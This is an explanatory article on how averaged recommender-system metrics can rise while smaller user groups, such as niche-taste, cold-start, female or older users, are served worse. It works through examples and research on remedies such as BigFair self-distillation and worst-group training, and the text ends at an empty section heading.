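# Whether better average recommendations hide losses for smaller groups of users, and whether users abandon the feature

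## How an average can rise while some users are served worse

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as films on a streaming site, songs in a playlist, products in a shop or posts in a feed. The catalogue is usually too big to browse, so the software scores every item by how well it is likely to suit the user and shows the highest-scoring few. Developers mostly judge these systems by a single number averaged over all users, which can rise even when some users get worse recommendations than before.

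Most recommenders learn their scores from the pooled behaviour of their users. One of the most common methods, collaborative filtering, assumes that similar people will prefer similar items (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). One version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the recorded ratings, clicks or purchases as closely as possible. Each film has only one list, and everyone who watched the film influences it. A person's recommendations therefore depend on what thousands of strangers did, which works very well for someone who resembles them.

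### How people score a recommender

Researchers usually start with offline evaluation. They hide part of each user's recorded history, have the system rank the catalogue using the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear near the top. Suppose the hidden part contains five films and the top ten recommendations include two of them. Precision, the share of recommendations that are hits, is 2 in 10, or 0.2. Recall, the share of hidden films that were recommended, is 2 in 5, or 0.4. Neither measure depends on where the hits appear in the list, but NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does. A hit at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total any ordering could produce to give a score from 0 to 1. The score is 0.55 if the two films are ranked first and second, and 0.20 if they are ranked ninth and tenth.

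These scores tend to be too low. Rampisela notes that a film the user would have loved but never came across is missing from the record, so recommending it counts as a miss.

A company with live traffic can run an A/B test instead. It randomly assigns users to the old or new system and compares the two groups' clicks, viewing hours or retention (the share of users who return after a given time). The difference between the two groups' means is the average effect.

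Both methods summarize their results as a mean. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, point out that a mean puts any set of systems in a clear order, which makes it easy to choose which one to deploy. But they object that there is "no such thing as an 'average user'", and that any change is likely to help some people and hurt others.

### A hundred users

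Take a service with 100 users, each of whom gets 10 useful recommendations a week. The company updates the system. Afterwards 80 of the users get 11.5 and the other 20 get 7. The new total is 80 × 11.5 + 20 × 7 = 1,060, so the mean has risen from 10 to 10.6, a gain of 6%. The 20 have lost nearly a third of what they had. (All this supposes that they stay; if they quit, they drop out of the average and it climbs to 11.5.)

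The general condition is short. Let w be the minority's share of users, l the loss per person in the minority and g the gain per person in the majority. The mean changes by (1 − w)g − wl, so it rises whenever

l < g × (1 − w)/w.

The multiplier (1 − w)/w is 4 for a 20% minority, 9 for a 10% group and 49 for a 2% group. In the example, the majority gained 1.5 each, so the mean would still have risen if the 20% minority had lost any amount less than 6 each, which is twice what it did lose.

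When a group makes up 2% of users, the average rises as long as each member loses less than 49 times what each other user gains. This condition gives the group almost no protection, because users can't lose more useful recommendations than they have. If everyone starts with 10 and the other users gain just over 2%, the average rises even if the group loses all of its useful recommendations. If the other users gain 1.5 each, the same is true for any group smaller than about 13% of users.

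An average counts gains and losses in absolute points, which matters when some users are easier to serve than others. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2021), a study of systems that predict a shopper's next grocery basket, gives an example with 11 users. Under the existing method, ten of them score 0.02 each, and one, whose basket is easier to predict, scores 0.4. One replacement doubles the score of each of the ten, which adds 0.2 points in total. A second doubles the one user's score and halves the other ten, which adds 0.4 points and removes 0.1, for a net gain of 0.3. The second replacement therefore has the higher average, even though it serves ten of the 11 users worse than the existing method does.

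Li and colleagues' shopping data show a somewhat similar pattern. In the records of TaFeng, a Chinese grocery store, 5.5% of shoppers filled more than four fifths of their next basket with things they had bought before. These shoppers contributed between 19% and 37% of the total score, depending on the method. For the 69% of shoppers whose next basket contained at most one fifth repeats, four recent methods did worse than a list of the store's best-sellers, although the same methods beat that list on average across all shoppers. However, Li and colleagues sorted shoppers by the same basket that the methods had to predict, so a method that relies on repeat purchases was unlikely to do well for people who happened not to repeat that time.

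### Averages over users and averages over clicks

So far every user has counted equally, but analysts can also give more weight to some users than others. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), a study of experiments at eBay, describes two ways to average a rate such as clicks per item shown. An analyst can divide total clicks by total items shown, which weights users in proportion to how much they use the service. The analyst can also calculate a rate for each user and average those rates, so that every user has the same weight.

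In a variation on the hundred-user example, 40 heavy users see 60 recommendations a week each, and 60 light users see 10 each. Everyone initially finds 20% of their recommendations useful. After an update, the rate rises to 23% for the heavy users and drops to 14% for the light ones, the same proportional changes as before. The pooled rate rises from 20% to 21.2% because the heavy users see 2,400 of the 3,000 recommendations, but the average of the users' own rates falls from 20% to 17.6%. The break-even condition still applies to the pooled rate, but w now stands for a share of activity, and the light users account for only 20% of the activity despite being 60% of the people.

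Dividing by the number of users does not fix this. Useful recommendations per user also rise here, from 6 to 6.36, because the pooled total rises while the number of users stays the same.

Real activity is about this lopsided. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) splits the users of three public datasets, covering visits to places and reviews of businesses and books, at the median level of activity. The busier half produced about 75% to 80% of all interactions. *User recommendation in reciprocal and bipartite social networks* (2013), a paper on online dating, gives a starker case with three members. A system finds 70 of one member's 100 contacts, but only 1 of 10 for each of the other two. Its recall, the share of contacts it finds, is 0.6 when all contacts are pooled and 0.3 when the three members'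 recalls are averaged (the paper prints 0.24, an arithmetic error).

Companies differ over whether to use a pooled average or an average of per-user rates. Nie and colleagues list papers from LinkedIn, Microsoft, Uber and Yandex that use the pooled average. They slightly prefer pooling for search experiments and per-user rates for advertising. In some eBay experiments, they found that the two averages moved in opposite directions. This may be a case of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend in pooled data is the reverse of the trend within each group.

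The design of a test can determine how much each group of users counts in the average. For the Netflix Prize, a public contest from 2006 to 2009 to predict film ratings, Netflix hid the last nine ratings of each user, whether that user had rated twenty films or a thousand. Koren (2009) observed in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that light raters therefore counted for much more in the test than in the training data. Koren, a member of the winning team, agreed with this design because a real system needs to "equally address all users, not just the heavy raters". Live tests tend to give heavy users more weight, because a test that runs for a week or two mostly catches people who visit often. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that heavy users can account for a good part of the difference between a test's result and what happens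 after launch.

### Why training favours common tastes

Training a model normally weights groups by size in the same way, because it minimises the average error over the recorded data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), where the groups are patients with different sets of medical tests, writes this average as the sum over groups of p × L, where p is the group's share of the data and L is its error. If a group makes up 2% of the data, an adjustment that cuts everyone else's error by one unit lowers the average as long as it adds less than 49 units to that group's error. Groups conflict only where they need different values for the same model parameters, and a model with enough capacity may fit both. Worst-group training, technically called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the error of the worst-served group instead of the average.

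When training stops also matters. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, found that users with unusual preferences need more passes over the data than mainstream users before the model serves them best. An engineer who stops training when average performance peaks may well stop too early for them.

Popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that many people already use, adds to this. Part of it comes from the data, where a few items collect most of the clicks. But recommenders also show popular items more often than their popularity in the data would warrant, which *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) treats as a separate cause. An experiment in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) suggests why. The researchers trained three kinds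 of model, took each model's table of predicted scores for all users and items, and broke it into independent patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest pattern almost exactly matched a list of how popular each item was, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) across models and datasets. Unusual preferences therefore have to affect the scores through the weaker patterns.

Users care most about how closely recommendations match their own taste. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) reviews several measures of how far recommendations stray from it. One of them, popularity lift, is the average popularity of the recommended items minus the average popularity of the items in the user's history, divided by the latter. If a listener's own songs average 1,000 plays and the recommended songs average 3,000, the lift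 is 2. Because popularity lift compares only averages, it can miss the mismatch when a listener who likes both big hits and obscure recordings is recommended only moderately popular songs. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) reported that every algorithm it compared recommended items much more popular than those users had chosen for themselves, and that the mismatch was worst for niche users. A mismatch in popularity doesn't necessarily mean the recommendations are poor, though, since someone with obscure tastes may still enjoy a hit.

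Niche users supplied at least as much data as other users in a study by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that a shortage of data from them doesn't explain their poor recommendations. The study classed users as niche if the items they chose were, on average, less popular than the median user's. This half of the users supplied between 50% and 55% of all interactions. Adding data from active niche users to a training set also improved overall recall more than adding data from any other group, on all three datasets. Unusual taste and a short history are therefore separate handicaps, and *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) likewise lists them as two possible reasons for poor recommendations. Active niche users probably get poor recommendations because their choices are spread over many items, each chosen by few other users from whom the system could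 learn.

### A gap, a loss and a smaller share of a gain

"Served worse" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another. A gap is a difference in recommendation quality between two groups under the same system. A loss is a fall in quality for a group when a new system replaces the old one. A group can also gain less than everyone else, so that a gap opens and nobody loses anything. The hundred users can illustrate all of these, in useful recommendations per week:

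| Case | 80 users, before and after | 20 users, before and after | Mean, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap, with no change | 11.5 → 11.5 | 7 → 7 | 10.6 → 10.6 |
| A loss | 10 → 11.5 | 10 → 7 | 10 → 10.6 |
| A smaller share of a gain | 10 → 11.5 | 10 → 10.2 | 10 → 11.24 |

The top two rows end with the same scores, 11.5 and 7, so a researcher who scores only the current system cannot tell whether an update left the 20 worse off. Much of the research on fairness to users has this limitation, since it typically compares how well one system serves different people. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) likewise describes a gap between users when it warns that a system can achieve high average utility while consistently under-serving those with niche interests. Establishing a loss requires scoring the same group under both the old and the updated system.

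Counting how many users each system serves better is straightforward offline, because a researcher can run the old and new systems on the same recorded history. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a chart for this purpose, the "helped-hurt histogram". The count is harder to make in an A/B test, where each user sees only one of the two systems.

The arithmetic shows that hidden losses are possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular update caused them. A live test may not settle the question, however many users it includes. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a test in which half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. These totals are equally consistent with the change affecting nobody and with it winning over half of the users while putting off the other half.

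Reporting results by group narrows the range of possible harm. Suppose that 50% of users return the next month under the old system and 53% under the new. These figures are compatible with no harm to anyone. Now suppose that the return rate rose from 50% to 57.5% among four fifths of users and fell from 50% to 35% among the remaining fifth. The overall rate is still 53%, but by Kallus's lower bound, the 15-point fall in that fifth means that at least 3% of all users would have returned under the old system but not under the new one.

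## Film and music recommenders scored by age, gender, activity and taste

Few public datasets include users' age and gender, so researchers comparing groups of users have relied on the same handful for years. Two of the main sources are MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, and Last.fm, which logs the music its members play. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) used both in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* to check whether people of different ages and genders get equally accurate recommendations.

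Ekstrand and Pera had piloted the idea the year before in *The Demographics of Cool* (2017). Their film data held a million ratings by 6,040 people who joined MovieLens in or before 2000, and their music data covered 359,347 Last.fm listeners. Most users in both datasets were men. The pilot compared a list of the most popular items with three kinds of collaborative filtering. One recommends items similar to those the user already likes, another bases its recommendations on the 30 most similar users, and the third uses matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item with 40 numbers.

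In both studies, the researchers averaged the offline scores over all users and within each age group and gender. The pilot's score depended on the position of the first hit in the list, while the 2018 study used NDCG.

In the pilot, several methods scored moderately higher for the largest groups, and the overall average stayed close to the largest group's score. The differences were small, but they could affect which method a company would choose. One item-based method had two versions, one using how many times a listener had played each artist and the other using only whether the listener had played the artist. On Last.fm, the version with play counts gave better results for some age groups and worse results for others, so by this measure, switching from either version to the other would make recommendations worse for some listeners.

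In 2018, Ekstrand and colleagues found statistically significant differences in recommendation quality between men and women, and in some cases between age groups. The differences sometimes followed group size, but smaller groups did not always get worse recommendations. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey led by Ekstrand, adds that the differences were not always in the same direction.

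In an ordinary offline test, a method can score well just by recommending popular films, because they fill most people's histories. Ekstrand and Pera repeated their test with a correction meant to cancel this advantage, which draws the test cases by item instead of by user. The recommendations then scored substantially higher for several of the smaller groups, particularly some age groups, than for the larger ones. A second correction changed little. Ekstrand and Pera left open which version of the test comes closer to what users experience, and their data can't show this because they didn't ask users about the recommendations.

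Men on MovieLens also rated more films than women, and people with long histories are easier to predict. In an analysis notebook for the pilot, researchers at Boise State University tried to separate the two effects. They averaged each user's NDCG over all the methods, fitted a curve that predicts this score from the number of ratings, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Men still scored higher than women, and the age differences remained. Ekstrand and colleagues also concluded that history length didn't explain the gaps.

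The make-up of the training data mattered more. When Ekstrand and colleagues resampled it to give men and women equal representation, the differences between them shrank substantially. This suggests that accuracy depends on how many similar people are in the data as well as on how much each person contributes. But discarding men's data may well shrink the gap by making recommendations worse for men rather than better for women. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* recommends resampling for finding the cause of a gap but expresses doubt about it as a remedy.

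Gaps can also come from what people ask for. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes an audit by Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) of a search engine that worked better for older users than for younger ones. The differences in satisfaction by age and gender almost disappeared when the auditors compared only searches of similar type and difficulty. Younger people were typing in harder queries and still got worse results, but engineers could now see which queries to work on.

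### The 2021 re-examination

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated and extended the 2018 analysis, which had found gender differences in both the film and the music data but significant age effects in only one of them. They again found significant differences by age and gender, though not on every accuracy metric. Women got less accurate recommendations than men, and accuracy fell steadily with age. Accuracy was also higher for people from countries with more users in the data.

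The age pattern is hard to explain by group size alone. The largest age group was 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.fm, so if only size mattered, accuracy would be highest in those groups and lower for both younger and older users. A steady decline with age would instead make accuracy highest for under-18s, who are a small minority.

Neophytou and colleagues also built a model that predicts each user's accuracy score from personal attributes. The strongest predictor was how much the person used the service, followed by how popular their choices were. Both vary between demographic groups, so differences in activity or taste may explain part of the apparent age or gender gap.

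This is compatible with the earlier finding that the length of people's histories didn't explain the gaps. Activity can be the best predictor of scores across all users while men and women with equally long histories still get different scores. The earlier correction also didn't account for how popular each person's choices were.

In music, at least, gender and popularity bias seem to be connected. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) compared the popularity of the music Last.fm users had played with the popularity of the music recommended to them. Most of the recommenders intensified popularity bias for women. Methods that added less bias didn't necessarily have lower accuracy (NDCG), so a company might reduce the bias without losing accuracy.

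### How the choice of metric can reverse the verdict

Recommendation accuracy varies with user activity, but whether more active users get more accurate recommendations depends on the metric. In *More Is Less*, Xuan, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested six recommenders on ten public datasets, including film ratings, Amazon purchases, Pinterest pins and Yelp reviews. They hid a fifth of each user's history and sorted the users into ten equal groups by number of interactions.

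Precision was higher for active users on every dataset. Recall was higher for inactive users, although the groups were nearly equal on Pinterest. Mean average precision, which also depends on where the hits appear in the list, was similar across groups on eight of the datasets but noticeably higher for active users on the two MovieLens datasets.

A small example can reproduce all of this. Suppose a heavy user has 50 hidden films, a light user has four, and each gets ten recommendations. The heavy user's list contains five hits, at ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the light user's contains two, at ranks 2 and 4.

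| Metric | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5/10 = 0.5 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Recall | 5/50 = 0.1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NDCG | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Average precision, as Xuan and colleagues define it, is the average of the precision at the rank of each hit. Both users have two hits in their first four recommendations, so their precision at rank 4 is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 at each of their other hits. Mean average precision averages this score over users.

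Some of the difference between the two users would remain even if the recommender were perfect. The light user has only four hidden films, so precision over ten recommendations can't go above 0.4. The heavy user has 50, so recall can't go above 0.2.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that recommendations, as measured by recall, get worse as people use a service more. This conclusion is risky because they compared different people instead of following the same people over time. Recall can also fall while recommendations improve. If someone's hidden films grew from four to 50 and their hits rose from two to five, each list would contain more useful films, but recall would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Xuan and colleagues also mention a different explanation from Ji and colleagues, who had earlier attributed similar results to tests that ignore the order in which people made their choices.

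A common shortcut makes the distortion larger. Ranking a whole catalogue takes a lot of computing, so many researchers rank each user's hidden items against only a random sample of items the user never chose. Xuan and colleagues sampled 99 for each hidden item. In the example, the light user's four films would then be ranked in a pool of 400, instead of the 3,706 films in the smaller MovieLens dataset. The heavy user's 50 films would need a pool of 5,000, which is more than the whole catalogue, so the test gets no easier for that user. On Pinterest, the shortcut turned roughly equal recall into a clear lead for inactive users.

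Precision is probably the measure closest to what people notice when they look at a list of ten films, since it counts how many of the ten are good. Recall matters more to someone who wants to find everything relevant, which few film viewers try to do.

Active users usually get higher NDCG scores. In later experiments by Xuan and colleagues, the most active quarter of users scored up to 60% above the average on film, beauty-product and book data, while the other three quarters scored below it. In the book data, the most active quarter supplied about 80% of the training interactions and the least active quarter supplied 3%. On Pinterest, where activity was more even, all four quarters scored about the same.

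### Users with unusual tastes

Comparisons by taste have given more consistent results than comparisons by age. *Popularity Bias in CF-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* covered music, films, books and anime, and found that people with little interest in popular items got significantly worse recommendations than everyone else. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a similar gap on Last.fm for two kinds of collaborative filtering. It used mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual preferences. A ten-item list limits precision and recall but not mean absolute error, so those limits can't explain the gap.

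Among listeners outside the mainstream, the ambient music group got more accurate predictions on average than mainstream listeners, while the hard rock group got the least accurate predictions of any group.

Splitting users by taste can also reveal a gap that splitting them by activity misses. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) split Last.fm users both ways. Most of the recommenders served the most active 5% and everyone else about equally well, but a gap appeared when the same users were split by how many popular items they had in their histories.

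Offline tests count users' undiscovered favourites as misses. Niche users may have more of these, so the tests may exaggerate the gaps for them, but the tests can't show by how much.

### Recommending a wider range of films

An obvious way to correct recommenders that favour popular items too heavily is to spread recommendations over more of the catalogue. In *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018) found that this can affect users very unevenly. They produced five recommendations for each of about 1,000 MovieLens users, then replaced some of these with other films whose predicted scores were above a set threshold. For one recommender, this raised the share of the catalogue appearing in at least one user's list from 1.6% to 60.5%, or from about 27 films to about 1,030.

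Leonhardt and colleagues then checked how many of each user's original top five films were still in the list. They measured inequality between users with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It rose from 0.002 to 0.201. The coefficient would be 0.2 if, for example, 80% of users kept all five films and the other 20% kept none.

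Inequality in predicted enjoyment rose much less. For each user, Leonhardt and colleagues divided the total predicted score of the recommended films by that of the original five. The Gini coefficient of this ratio rose from 0.0001 to 0.036. The system probably rated many of the replacements almost as highly as the films they displaced.

The way the measures work made some increase in inequality almost certain. Before any replacements, everyone has their own top five, so everyone scores 100% and inequality is zero. Replacements that affect some users more than others can only raise it. Both measures are also accurate only if the system's own predictions are correct, and those may be wrong for a person with unusual tastes. A replacement counted as a loss might be a film the person would have preferred. The experiment gives a good reason to check which users lose out from a diversity update,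 but it can't show that anyone enjoyed their recommendations less.

### Old data and missing users

The people in these datasets aren't a random sample of any population. MovieLens users, for example, chose to sign up and rate films, and they reported their own ages and genders. Later MovieLens releases omit demographic information, so researchers who study age and gender still use data from people who joined by 2000. Many of the least active users, who are the hardest to serve, are also missing. Xuan and colleagues removed people with fewer than five interactions from eight of their ten datasets.

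*Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of children, but LFM-2b, the music dataset used in that study's main experiment, is no longer available. The finding about women and popularity bias came from the same dataset, so other researchers can't easily check that either. Ungruh and colleagues used a different collection of Last.fm histories, with about a billion plays by 44,349 people, and added a set of book ratings to the MovieLens data. Children supplied under 3% of the film and book interactions and about 11% of the plays.

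The earlier study trained each music recommender twice, once on everyone's histories and once on children's alone, to see whether older users' data pulled the recommendations away from what children like. Most methods matched children's favourite genres reasonably well, but for some, data from the older majority skewed the recommendations. In the 2025 repeat, some differences between children and other users held across films, music and books, but others appeared in only one dataset or domain, so a gap measured on one service is weak evidence about another.

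Even a gap that appears repeatedly may come partly from how satisfaction is measured. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* points out that equally satisfied users may behave differently, so clicks and session lengths can misrepresent one group more than another. It also argues that one user's good recommendations don't usually cause another's bad ones, because quality isn't a fixed amount to be divided among users. A gap alone is therefore not evidence that serving one group better made recommendations worse for another.

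### A loss that the overall score concealed

Few of these studies scored an old and a new version of a recommender on the same people, but the later experiments by Xuan and colleagues did. Records of behaviour contain what people chose but no reliable list of what they disliked. Training therefore matches each chosen item with one or more items the user didn't choose, and the model learns to rank the chosen one higher. Xuan and colleagues raised the number of unchosen items matched with each chosen item from one to as many as 16.

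NDCG over all users generally rose, and the most active quarter of users always gained, but the least active quarter often did not. Xuan and colleagues charted six combinations of method and dataset, using beauty products and books. In three of them, the least active quarter scored lower at every setting above one than at one. An engineer who watched only the overall score could have adopted the change and made recommendations worse for these users. The same can happen when a company makes its model larger.

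Xuan and colleagues think the extra unchosen items add noise, since the user would have liked some of them. Only a long record, like an active user's, can outweigh that noise. They then gave inactive users fewer unchosen items and active users more. Compared with a setting of 16 for everyone, this raised recall by 0.6% to 2.9% across all users and by 1.8% to 5.8% for the worst-served group.

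## A large news recommender and its users with little history

News sites often have to choose articles for readers with almost no reading history. In *Are Big Recommendation Models Fair to Cold Users?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) classed readers with at most five past clicks as cold users and everyone else as heavy users. They found that training a large news recommender until its overall score peaked made it slightly worse for cold users than stopping earlier.

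The researchers used two sets of click records. MIND, a public dataset, covers a million readers over six weeks, with an average history of 37 clicks. The other came from a commercial news platform in the summer of 2021 and covers 18.3 million readers, who averaged 226 clicks. Cold users made up 11.1% of the readers in MIND and 8.7% on the platform. The researchers used the last week of clicks in each dataset for testing.

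All the models combined the titles of the articles a person had clicked into a summary of that person's interests, then used it to predict whether the person would click on a new article. The three small models each had about 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers), more than 17 million of which represented individual words. The three large models each had about 111 million and processed the titles with a language model already trained on general text (BERT, RoBERTa or UniLM).

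### What happened to the overall score

Wu and colleagues tracked one small and one large model on MIND during training. The small model kept improving for both heavy users and users with little history. The large model also kept improving for heavy users, but its accuracy for users with little history began to fall after about 100,000 training steps.

Their accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader ignored. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The researchers compared two saved versions of each model, the one that scored best on cold users and the one that scored best overall. These are the results for the UniLM model on MIND:

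| Saved version | All users | Heavy users | Cold users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for cold users | 70.37 | 70.96 | 65.64 |
| Best overall | 70.57 | 71.23 | 65.32 |
| Difference | +0.20 | +0.27 | −0.32 |

The overall score therefore rose while cold users lost accuracy. Cold users were 11% of the total, so the multiplier (1 − w)/w is about 8. They could have lost almost 2.2 points, nearly seven times their actual loss, before the overall score stopped rising.

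Cold users lost 0.35 points with BERT and 0.37 with RoBERTa. With UniLM, the only model the researchers tested on the commercial platform, they lost 0.55. These losses are measured from the best score cold users ever had, so they can't be negative, and random variation alone would produce a small loss. The small models' losses, between 0.03 and 0.06, give a rough idea of the size of that variation, which is too small to explain the large models' losses.

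Wu and colleagues call the problem on the commercial platform severe, which seems too strong. A loss of 0.55 points means the model puts between five and six more pairs of articles per thousand in the wrong order.

Cold users also did much better with a large model than with a small one. The best small model scored 63.29 for cold users and 69.64 for heavy users. Switching to the UniLM version with the best overall score would have raised these scores by 2.03 and 1.59 points, so cold users would have gained more. They would have done better still with an earlier version of the same large model, and choosing the version with the best overall score would have given up about a seventh of the improvement available to them.

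### Why longer training might hurt cold users

Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users' behaviour contains richer patterns that are easier to learn, and that a large model has enough spare capacity to fit them. Early in training, a model can learn patterns that improve predictions for everyone, such as that people who click on football stories tend to click on more of them. Much of what is left to learn may appear only in long histories, such as how someone's interests combine. All readers share the same parameters, so learning this can make predictions worse for someone with three clicks.

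The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and their small and large models differed in more than size. Only the large models had general training on text, and they also learned in much smaller steps. Whatever the cause, a fairly early version of the model served cold users best. Pan and colleagues found that models need extra training to serve people with unusual tastes, so stopping training at the same point is unlikely to suit both groups.

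### BigFair: practising on shortened histories

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, BigFair, makes the model practise recommending from short histories. It uses self-distillation, in which a model's own predictions become the target for a second set of its predictions. For each training example, BigFair:

1. deletes a random half of the articles in the user's history;
2. has the model score the same candidate articles twice, once from the full history and once from the shortened one;
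3. measures how far the second set of scores is from the first;
4. adds this distance to the ordinary prediction error, which depends only on the full history, and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of y × ln(y/ŷ) over the candidates, where y is a candidate's score from the full history and ŷ is its score from the shortened one. Suppose the full history gives one article a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, while the shortened history gives each of the five 0.2. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 4 × 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. It is 0 when the two sets of scores match.

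Deleting clicks at random leaves the mix of a person's interests roughly as it was, so the two predictions ought to be similar. A model that depends on details found only in long histories will fail this test and have to change.

On MIND, BigFair raised accuracy for cold users with all three large models, beyond the best level they had reached at any point in ordinary training, without reducing accuracy for heavy users. On the commercial platform, results improved for cold users and slightly for heavy users. Cold users' accuracy also generally kept rising with the overall score during training, so choosing the version with the best overall score no longer put them at a disadvantage.

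BigFair worked best when it deleted half of the clicks in a user's history. If it removes too few, the shortened histories don't resemble those of cold users, and if it removes too many, little information about the person is left. Deleting half only partly imitates a cold user, since the models read up to 50 past clicks and a shortened history can still contain 25. But it was enough to show that recommendations could improve for heavy users without getting worse for cold users.

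### Training for the worst-served group

BigFair works without sorting users into groups, whereas basic worst-group training requires a group label for each user. Worst-group training minimises the largest of the group errors L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ, while ordinary training minimises their average weighted by each group's share of the data, p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ.

Suppose one model has an error of 2 for 90% of users and 5 for the other 10%, and a second model has errors of 2.4 and 3 for the same groups. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, 2.3 against 2.46. Worst-group training selects the second because its largest group error is 3 instead of 5.

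The software gives each group a weight. After each batch of data, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's error and η is a step size that the engineer sets, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. For example, if three groups start with equal weights and their errors stay at 2, 3 and 5, a step size of 0.01 raises the worst-served group's weight from 33% to 39% after ten batches. A step size of 0.1 raises it to 84%, and the model learns little about the other two groups.

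Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, ran into this problem when they set the step size to 0.1. They also found that the error of a group with little data varied greatly from batch to batch, which made its weight unstable. Their version of the method uses a running average of each group's error instead of its latest value.

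They tested it on MovieLens and on Amazon book reviews, with about 137,000 users in each. They sorted users by how many popular items they had chosen into "blockbuster", "diverse" and "niche" groups. Blockbuster users made up just over half of each dataset, while niche users made up 17% on MovieLens and 13% on Amazon. The scores are recall for the top 100 recommendations:

| Data and training method | Blockbuster | Diverse | Niche | All users |
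|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ordinary | 0.457 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| MovieLens, worst-group | 0.451 | 0.288 | 0.222 | 0.365 |
| Amazon books, ordinary | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Amazon books, worst-group | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.146 |

Worst-group training raised both the average score and the worst group's score on both datasets. On MovieLens, blockbuster viewers did slightly worse, so this time the higher average hid a loss for the majority. Niche viewers there have much longer histories, which tends to lower their recall. On Amazon, niche readers were already the best-served group under ordinary training.

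The Amazon result shows why simply giving more weight to small groups can fail. When Wen and colleagues weighted groups in inverse proportion to their size, recall rose from 0.153 to 0.194 for niche readers, who needed help least, and fell from 0.129 to 0.119 for blockbuster readers. Average recall stayed at 0.130.

The team also simulated ten rounds in which a recommender made suggestions to MovieLens users, collected their simulated reactions and trained again on the results. Under ordinary training, the average relevance of recommendations to niche users, a fifth of the total, fell from 0.3 to 0.09. The overall average stayed about level, so the other users must have gained roughly 0.05 on average. The three groups of users had supplied almost equal amounts of data, so a shortage of data from niche users didn't cause the drop. Worst-group training kept the worst group's score steady. However,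 the simulated niche users always favoured unpopular films, and real people are probably less consistent.

### When the average suffers

Amazon researchers later tried worst-group training on a sequential recommender, which predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of their earlier ones. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) used product views from about 22,000 visitors in the Retailrocket e-commerce dataset and ratings from about 6,000 MovieLens users. The researchers grouped people by taste or by history length and varied the group sizes.

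Worst-group training usually raised the overall NDCG or left it about the same. When Acharya and colleagues divided the Retailrocket data equally between people with short, medium and long histories, it raised the score from 0.225 to 0.237, and all three groups gained. A version that needs no group labels usually did even better. Part of the overall gain may come from model selection, because the researchers tried five step sizes for worst-group training and kept the one with the best overall score on validation data. Ordinary training has no such setting to adjust.

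Weighting groups by inverse size made recommendations much worse on MovieLens. In one test, the users with the longest histories made up 2% of the total, so each received a weight of about 50, compared with about 2 for everyone else. The overall score fell from 0.196 to 0.162, and the score for the favoured 2% fell from 0.138 to 0.091. These weights give about 120 people a very large influence on training, and the model may have learned their individual quirks instead of patterns that would help predict their next film.

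A company can also protect badly served groups after training, when it decides which of the scored items to show. Seputis and colleagues did this offline with a setting that shifts priority from the ordinary average to the worst-served group. Gaps between groups narrowed, while overall usefulness to users remained competitive.

### Groups that overlap or have the wrong labels

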